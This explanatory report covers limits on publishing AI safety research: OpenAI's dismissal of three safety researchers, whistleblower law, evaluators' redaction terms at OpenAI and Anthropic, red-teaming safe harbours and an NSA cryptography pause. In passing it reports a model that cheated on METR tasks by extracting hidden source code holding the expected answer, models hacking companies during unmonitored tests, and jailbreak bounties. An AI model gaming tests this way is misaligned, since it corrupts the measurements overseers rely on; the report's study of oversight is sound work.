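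On 8 October, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight and advisory groups. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called the conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

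The table sets OpenAI's account, including what the Journal reported, beside the answers in the researchers' letter and posts.

| Matter | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | They broke clear policies on sensitive information | They kept to the norms of the time, and OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation |
| The Astra article | It reportedly set off the leak inquiry | They were not the source, do not know who was, and saw it undermine their own work |
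| Korbak and METR | No public link between METR and the dismissals | OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job |
| Balesni's work with other companies | No public details | He discussed it with executives and board members, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang and an executive's email | No public details | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
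| Signal | Not an approved app, but not the sole reason | Their letter does not address it |
| A memo to the board | No public details | Rumours accused them of sharing one, but OpenAI never raised it with them |
| Motive | Trust, and the handling of information | Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests |

OpenAI has a reasonable case for strictness. Safety researchers need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets, and someone had apparently just leaked one. Free Press Journal reports that around the same time, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. An employer also can't check what its staff shared if they used disappearing messages on an unapproved app. But people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy too, and the setting also destroys evidence that could clear the sender.

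The researchers' answer is strongest on Korbak, because a company that appoints someone to talk to an evaluator should be able to tell him which conversation went too far. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason orally, not in writing, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not disclose specifics.

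Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her over the executive's email, which doesn't fit the usual summary that OpenAI fired three people for talking to outsiders. If her account is complete, dismissal looks very harsh for an accident that she reported herself. OpenAI may have found something else, but neither side has described it.

### What outsiders cannot determine

Nobody outside the dispute knows exactly what the three shared, or with whom. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The possible recipients mentioned in the various accounts are METR, Greenblatt and The Information. Telling METR too much about an incident it was investigating would be a much smaller offence than giving a reporter a secret design. If the Signal messages have disappeared,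 OpenAI may not be able to establish what they contained either.

The company's motive is just as hard to establish. The Journal described all three as having campaigned inside OpenAI for outside scrutiny, so they shared that cause as well as the accusation against them. Establishing the motive would require knowing whether OpenAI also dismisses engineers who discuss secret designs on Signal but have never criticised its safety work, which only its disciplinary records could show.

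*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion piece by three people who help AI whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI was hypocritical. Altman had endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators on 12 September. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". But a company can consistently want evaluators inside and still punish staff who share things with them outside the agreed channels. The central dispute is whether OpenAI had actually agreed on any channels with its staff.

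### The earlier case of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff over alleged leaks before. Riley notes that it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Aschenbrenner gave his account in a podcast interview, which Mowshowitz summarised that June.

Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against spies. After a major security incident, he shared it with the board, and the company gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI later searched his communications and accused him of leaking a planning document he had sent to outside researchers six months earlier. He said he had removed the confidential parts first. The company objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027–2028, which he said reflected a public goal of his team. It also accused him of not being forthcoming because he could not remember who had received the document.

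Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that he would have received only a warning if he hadn't written the security memo. None of the three researchers dismissed in 2026 has reported such an explicit admission, so the public evidence of retaliation is stronger in his case. But it rests on his word. Mowshowitz had seen no denial from OpenAI more than a week after the interview, which is weak confirmation at best, since employers often refuse to discuss individual dismissals.

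In 2024, OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner shortly before his first equity, worth nearly $1 million, was due to vest. It offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers, and he refused.

In both years OpenAI accused people of sharing internal material with outside researchers, and the accused replied that they had removed the sensitive parts and followed normal practice. OpenAI may be using its confidentiality rules against inconvenient staff, or safety staff may break those rules more often because they have more reason to talk to outsiders.

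### What the researchers asked for, and what followed

Korbak and colleagues ended their letter with three requests to OpenAI. They asked it to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and not use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. They also asked it to preserve monitorability and avoid developments that would reduce it further. Finally, they asked it to support open dialogue between its researchers and outside safety groups, and to state clearly how employees may work with those groups.

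In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on 16 November outside assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR therefore kept its place, and the most specific fear expressed in the letter has not come true.

Under the arrangement's new rules, Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If any other employee approaches Apollo's assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

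Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the list.

These rules partly answer the third request. An approved employee now knows much better what she may do with Apollo. But OpenAI does not appear to have published wider rules for staff who want to talk to other outside researchers, such as Greenblatt. An employee who isn't on the list also can't privately tell Apollo that something is wrong, because Apollo would have to involve her employer.

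### How a dismissal deters other people

According to Forlini, Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was "you could be next, without being told why". A dismissal can give remaining employees that impression even if the company does not intend it.

Suppose Jonas, the invented colleague who cancelled his talk after Mara's dismissal, has $1 million in unvested shares and is thinking of phoning an evaluator about a flaw in a test. His job seems to allow the call. Before any dismissals, he might have put his chance of being fired for it at 0.1%, an expected loss of $1,000. After his company fires somebody for talking to an evaluator, he might put it at 3%, which raises his expected loss to $30,000. Since he bears all of the risk and the public gets most of the benefit, he'll probably leave the flaw for somebody else to mention.

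How far this fear spreads depends on how much Jonas knows about the offence. If his company explained that it had fired a colleague for sending a secret design through a private app, he could make his call on an approved line and stop worrying. If he hears only that she "mishandled sensitive information", he has to wonder whether any of his own dealings with outsiders might count. A company may have good reasons to withhold the details, including the dismissed person's privacy, but withholding them increases the deterrent effect.

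A vague rule deters more of the speech that a company permits than a clear rule does, even if the clear rule is stricter. Suppose one company forbids any contact with evaluators without a manager's written approval, and another tells staff to use good judgement. The first rule is stricter, but an employee with approval can talk without fear. The second forbids less on paper, but a cautious employee will avoid even permitted conversations because she can't tell which ones are forbidden. American courts strike down vague laws on speech partly because such laws also deter legal speech.

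A clear rule can still be a bad one. Apollo's terms are clear about unapproved staff, but they make no exception for confidential tips. A clear ban on all contact with outsiders would do more harm than a vague rule that some employees were brave enough to test.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree about which kind of rule applied. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and the use of "non-approved communication channels" as misconduct. This wording is clear enough for an employee who emails a reporter, but much less so for one whose job is to speak to METR, because it then matters who can authorise which disclosures. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" because the investigation had no precedent. Balesni believed that senior people supported his work, which is different from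 having their written permission.

The exit agreements had caused similar uncertainty. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* interpreted one clause as forbidding anything that might harm OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, argued that it forbade only stealing the company's business relationships, and the post acknowledged that he might be right. Someone who could lose millions might not have wanted to rely on his reading.

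There is little direct evidence that the October dismissals silenced other staff. The researchers reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but they have an obvious interest in the claim. Kempner's survey makes it plausible, since many of the health researchers she questioned held back even though none had lost any money. But more than 20 people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic talked to Axios for an article in November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). Some people are evidently still willing to talk, though not necessarily under their own names. Comparing how often OpenAI's staff consulted outside researchers before and after October would give better evidence.

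### The routes that remain

Current employees can still voice general worries in public. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on social media that there was some chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade, The New Voice of Ukraine reports. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI warned that models increasingly recognise when people are watching them. The speakers' positions give these statements weight, but readers can't check them against internal results.

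Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 so he could speak, as Kokotajlo had in 2024. People take a resignation seriously because it costs the speaker a salary and often a lot of equity. Resigning also frees the speaker from needing a manager's approval, but not from the duty of confidentiality. A former employee can explain why she lost confidence in her employer, but usually can't publish the experiment that changed her mind. She also stops learning about new models once she leaves.

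Testimony to a legislature can convey more, because lawmakers can ask follow-up questions, demand documents and compare a witness's account with the company's. OpenAI's policy lets staff report to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling the company first. But a hearing is a poor place to present a technical result, because a witness may have five minutes to explain an experiment to people who have never trained a model, and a confidential session gives other researchers nothing to examine.

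An anonymous source can reveal a dispute while it is still going on and keep her job. In the Axios interviews, people described a split between researchers who wanted to pause the training of new models and others who thought humans could keep control. Twenty interviews are decent evidence that the split exists, but much weaker evidence of who is right, because a source who gives the exact test, date and score may identify herself. Reporters also choose whom to quote, and unhappy employees have more reason to contact them.

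### What whistleblower law protects

Companies' own policies offer some protection. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports a concern in good faith, internally or to an outside authority. An employee can escalate a safety concern anonymously, and it may reach a board committee, but the process only checks that the right people made the decision with enough information and is not a formal investigation. In an undated assessment, AIWI, a group that presses AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, judged OpenAI's the most comprehensive. It also noted that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published theirs.

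California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes some of these promises legally binding. As passed in 2025, it protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. The danger need not involve a broken law, which partly answers the complaint in the right-to-warn letter.

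Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect workers who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to the government or within their company, and it would stop employers from using contracts to waive that protection.

None of this clearly covers what OpenAI accused the three researchers of doing. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, wrote that existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or people inside their company. Bullock knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He had no firm opinion on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers. An outside group has no public mandate and may not be able to keep secrets from spies, but it may be the only body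 able to understand the evidence.

European law is somewhat broader. Since August 2026 the whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. According to an appendix to OpenAI's policy, the directive can also protect people who go to the media or a civil society group, but only if they already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe either that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger or that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

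Even the European rules are meant for warnings about lawbreaking or imminent danger, and most research reports neither. Suppose Mara finds a modest flaw in how her company tests its chatbot. If she believes it breaks the law, she can tell a regulator, who may investigate but has no duty to publish her data. If she posts the paper without permission, she will struggle to show that the flaw posed an imminent danger, and her employer can treat the paper as a leak. An economist who finds that her company's product is destroying jobs has even less protection, because job losses are generally legal and are not a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

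## How free are outside evaluators and academics to publish what they find?

An AI company can't fire an outside evaluator, but it can refuse to work with her again. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies also give METR access to models and free tokens, the units they use to measure usage. Because so few companies work with outside evaluators in this way, an evaluator that lost access to one would have much less to study.

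Testing only the products on sale would not remove this dependence, because companies often run different versions internally. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI as saying that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Anthropic has acknowledged that when its Claude models hacked three companies during tests, they were running without the safety monitoring it applies to public versions. An academic with an ordinary subscription would have studied a safer, monitored version.

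Evaluators can avoid financial and personal conflicts of interest more easily than they can avoid depending on companies for access. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its largest assessment there. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. But METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

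### What the contract settles

An access agreement affects publication mainly through four terms:

- who may redact the report
- on what grounds
- whether the evaluator may tell readers about the redactions
- who approves the release

Companies can usually redact what evaluators publish, so the permitted grounds for redaction matter a great deal. Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request cuts to confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Anthropic's agreement with METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which covers nearly all the evidence an evaluator collects inside a company.

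When METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post before it was published. In a footnote, METR (2026) said that both sides informally understood this as a check for secrets, and that METR had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

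The post that OpenAI approved contained unflattering findings about its model. METR had caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The cheating also made the measurement unreliable. Sol had even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success.

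OpenAI's cuts to an earlier METR report, on GPT-5, also seem to have been minor. Lucas Sato of METR listed them as details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said none had affected METR's conclusions. So the informal understanding has worked in the cases METR has described, though none involved a finding that would have stopped a launch.

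### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. If a company's models help build their successors, the company may improve its models faster than anyone can check them.

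*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate nearer 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration, but called that guess substantially uncertain.

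Readers can see part of the basis for this. Anthropic combines its models' results on many benchmarks into one score, and METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other versions of the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It also marked important gaps in the text and added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement that comes from better methods), and details of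 bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been withheld.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said rivals could use the commercially sensitive details to speed up their own research. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

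The reason is plausible, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research also shows how to speed it up, and anyone who worries about a race between AI companies should hesitate to publish it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so readers can't tell from them which motive mattered more. The subject does seem to explain why Anthropic redacted so much. Earlier in 2026 METR had studied a different subject, the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of the companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

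Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check in which METR would have examined how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact, and a right to disclose redactions would not have applied. Readers know about the check because METR reported that it had been planned.

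### What Anthropic had told the public in August

METR published a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report on the same day. In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less confident. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

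METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public sentence was arithmetically defensible but omitted the company's own doubt. News coverage then repeated the firmer version. For example, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

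The November estimate alone does not prove the August statement wrong, because they use different baselines. In August Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared the rate of improvement in October 2026 with that of an earlier period. The main evidence that Anthropic understated the acceleration is the difference between the public and private versions of its report, and outsiders would not know about that difference if METR had been unable to describe the private version.

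In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What a reader can still check

Outsiders can run public benchmarks on Anthropic's released models to see whether their scores have risen faster since October 2025, and they can do the same for other companies' models. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR offered two explanations, both of which other researchers can investigate: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

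Readers can't check the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, or whether the withheld measures support a figure of two better than one of 1.3. METR admitted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even an honest and competent evaluator may choose the wrong one, and other scientists can't correct the mistake if they haven't seen the data. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

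METR's record gives some grounds for trust. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. METR published this criticism, and Anthropic still gave it deeper access three months later.

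METR has not always judged whether Anthropic was right to withhold information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether the omission was appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic had shown METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of that earlier report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude. An evaluator who sees both can tell the public whether the redactions are misleading. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence would help more, because readers could see whether two teams reach the same figure.

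Few people who work on outside safety reviews ask for everything to be public. Homewood and colleagues considered how much a company should disclose after an outside review of whether it follows its own safety rules. Even their most demanding option is a public summary, with the detailed results going privately to selected parties. They support caution with a case from another industry, in which an insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data.

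### Altman's promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators much more access. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI in a letter of limiting independent accountability, and asked whether it had restricted any information for an audit by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Three days later Sam Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, matching a pledge by Anthropic.

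Anthropic was the first company to begin. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that it had started giving such access to a METR team. The six evaluators received company hardware, office space and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes. The November assessment shows that a company can remove material even without a veto.

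OpenAI set out its own principles for assessors on 22 September. They included time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers routinely allow such a delay, which protects users if it is short. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce followed in November.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, disclosed the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing how well the company's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour. They would be able to see a handful of models and the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce would take no payment, but OpenAI would have to approve each team member and would decide on any request for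 more access. Transluce wrote that the arrangement was "not comparable" to employee-like access.

| Arrangement | Access | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with nearly the same tools as the company's own risk assessors | Certain sensitive findings | Whether there are redactions, and whether conclusions depend on them |
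| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nobody confirms | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models and selected tests | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions |

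The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying of these terms. The Hugging Face break-in began inside OpenAI, during a test in which the company had deliberately left safeguards off. If Transluce found a similar danger in an unreleased OpenAI model, it could not publish the result. It would give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them. But nobody else would see the findings, so the public would have to rely on a committee within OpenAI's own structure to respond well.

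Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. That right gives OpenAI an incentive to be reasonable, since a report listing many refused requests would look bad, but readers still wouldn't learn what the missing evidence contained.

By early December OpenAI had not met the pledge Altman made on 12 September. Mowshowitz welcomed the four agreements but argued that they fell short of employee-level access. Goodfire's findings, for instance, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which he thought looked a lot like contract work. He also noted that OpenAI had presented the agreements as fulfilling its White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. OpenAI may still meet the pledge. It and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment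 in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

### Researchers without an agreement

Most academics have no agreement with an AI company and use ordinary accounts under the same terms of service as everybody else. Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a chatbot will help a teenager hide an eating disorder. She has to pose as the teenager hundreds of times and use the tricks that a determined teenager might try. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures, and an automated filter can't easily distinguish her from someone who wants the advice. If the company closes her account, she can't finish the experiment or repeat the part she has done.

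Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film concept artist, during his work with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showing that the company's image generator would produce close copies of frames from well-known films. Southen opened two more accounts to complete the work, and Midjourney banned those too, as he and Marcus recounted in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024. They still published their findings, but a student on a deadline might have chosen another topic.

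Computer-misuse law adds a more remote but more frightening risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and it also lets companies sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the act narrowly, which makes it harder to treat a breach of a website's terms as a crime. A year later the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy does not stop companies from suing, and because it is about security flaws, it may not cover a study of an AI model's racist answers or bad medical advice.

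Copyright law raises a similar problem because it forbids bypassing digital locks. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other flaws in generative AI, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. The office reasoned that the obstacles the researchers described came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

### The safe-harbour proposal

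Shayne Longpre and colleagues had asked for this in March 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its flaws.) They argued that AI companies' terms, written to stop misuse, also made researchers afraid to test models or release what they found. More than 100 researchers signed an accompanying open letter.

The proposal has two parts. In a *legal* safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. In a *technical* safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for that testing. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue them could still stop their work by suspending their accounts.

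The obvious objection is that anyone caught misusing a model will claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, and that companies could give reasons for suspensions and hear appeals. Companies could still act against people who caused harm. Vouching works well for a student at a large university but would have worked less well for Southen, who had no laboratory to vouch for him, so the appeals process may matter more.

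Companies already protected people who reported ordinary security bugs, and some have since extended this protection to people who report flaws in models. In August 2024 Anthropic invited researchers to look for "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects, and offered up to $15,000 for each. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that could defeat its safeguards on biology. It vetted the participants and put their prompts, the model's answers and the findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

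Paying researchers to find a flaw on condition that they don't publish it is sensible when the flaw lets users get help with a biological weapon, but the same terms applied to the study of eating disorders would leave parents and doctors uninformed. Longpre and colleagues returned to the subject in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard reports of AI flaws and a central body to pass them to every affected company.

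In January 2026 HackerOne, a firm that runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard promise that comes closest to what Longpre and colleagues originally proposed. Companies that adopt it agree to recognise good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and exempt researchers from some restrictive terms, but it does not bind other companies. None of the largest AI companies appears to have adopted everything in the original proposal, and protection against account bans remains the weakest part.

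### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Some outsiders study AI companies without testing their models, by reading corporate filings and interviewing former staff. In 2025 OpenAI sent several of them subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents. NBC News counted at least seven non-profits that received one, including Encode, which campaigns for AI laws, and The Midas Project, a small watchdog that had investigated OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional business.

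The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk, who was suing to block the restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. He noted that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. A company in court may reasonably ask whether its opponent is secretly paying for a public campaign against it.

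The recipients thought OpenAI had asked for far more than that. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, the California AI safety law that Encode supported. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI had demanded his organisation's communications about the restructuring with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees. He also denied receiving funding from Musk.

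Kwon's reason explains asking about money much better than it explains asking for messages about a state law. Lawyers often ask for more than they need and negotiate afterwards, so the breadth of the requests alone doesn't prove an intent to frighten. But Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI employee who had opposed the 2024 right-to-warn letter, objected publicly, writing that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

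Calvin and Johnston kept speaking out, and California passed SB 53, but the subpoenas still did harm. Johnston said that insurers refused to cover The Midas Project because of its subpoena, a serious problem for a tiny organisation that publishes criticism of a very rich one. The demand for communications with former employees may do more lasting harm. Outside researchers depend on former employees for much of what they know about the company, and a former employee who learns that OpenAI's lawyers have asked for a watchdog's correspondence has a good reason not to write to one.

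## When do national security concerns keep AI research from being published?

A government that thinks a finding would help an enemy can restrict what people publish even if they have never worked for it or taken its money, while a company can restrict only its own staff and outsiders who need something from it.

National security can keep research unpublished in several ways, and in some of them the researcher learns very little about the decision.

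| Mechanism | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | An authorised official makes information secret, and only people with a security clearance may see it | The design of military codes |
| Export control | Researchers need a licence to share certain technical data with foreigners | Encryption, which American law long treated as a munition |
| Grant conditions | A funder may review results before the researcher publishes | A 60-day review clause in a 1980 grant for cryptography |
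| Informal request | An official asks, without a legal order | The reported request in 2026 that AI companies pause cryptography research |
| Anticipation | A researcher avoids a subject or a funder in case one of the other measures follows | A cryptographer who refused an intelligence agency's money because it might classify his work |

Classification is the most drastic of these measures, but the executive order that President Obama signed in 2009 limits its use. Officials may not classify information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. They can generally classify only what the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, which mostly excludes discoveries that an AI company makes with its own money on its own computers. Nuclear weapons are an exception, since American law treats their design as secret no matter who works it out.

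According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), American officials have applied export rules even to open scientific meetings inside the United States, because a foreigner in the audience might take the data home.

An informal request has no such limits, because the recipient is legally free to refuse. But the recipient also has no formal decision to appeal, and a company that sells to the government or hopes to avoid new regulation may feel pressure to comply.

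### The cryptography pause of 2026

Encryption protects a message by requiring anyone without the key to solve a mathematical problem that is too hard. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding those factors from 3,233 takes longer, and no published method can factor 600-digit numbers in a useful time on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could, so governments have been moving towards "post-quantum" systems that rely on different mathematics.

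AI models have become good at finding flaws in cryptographic systems, and at first companies published the results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published four more papers on lattice cryptography, one of the main foundations of post-quantum encryption. One describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

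Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses that they did not publish. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told the US government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. They told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones.

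On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reported that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use. On 3 December The New York Times reported that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

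In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported these promptly to the government and were consulting it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They neither announced nor denied a pause.

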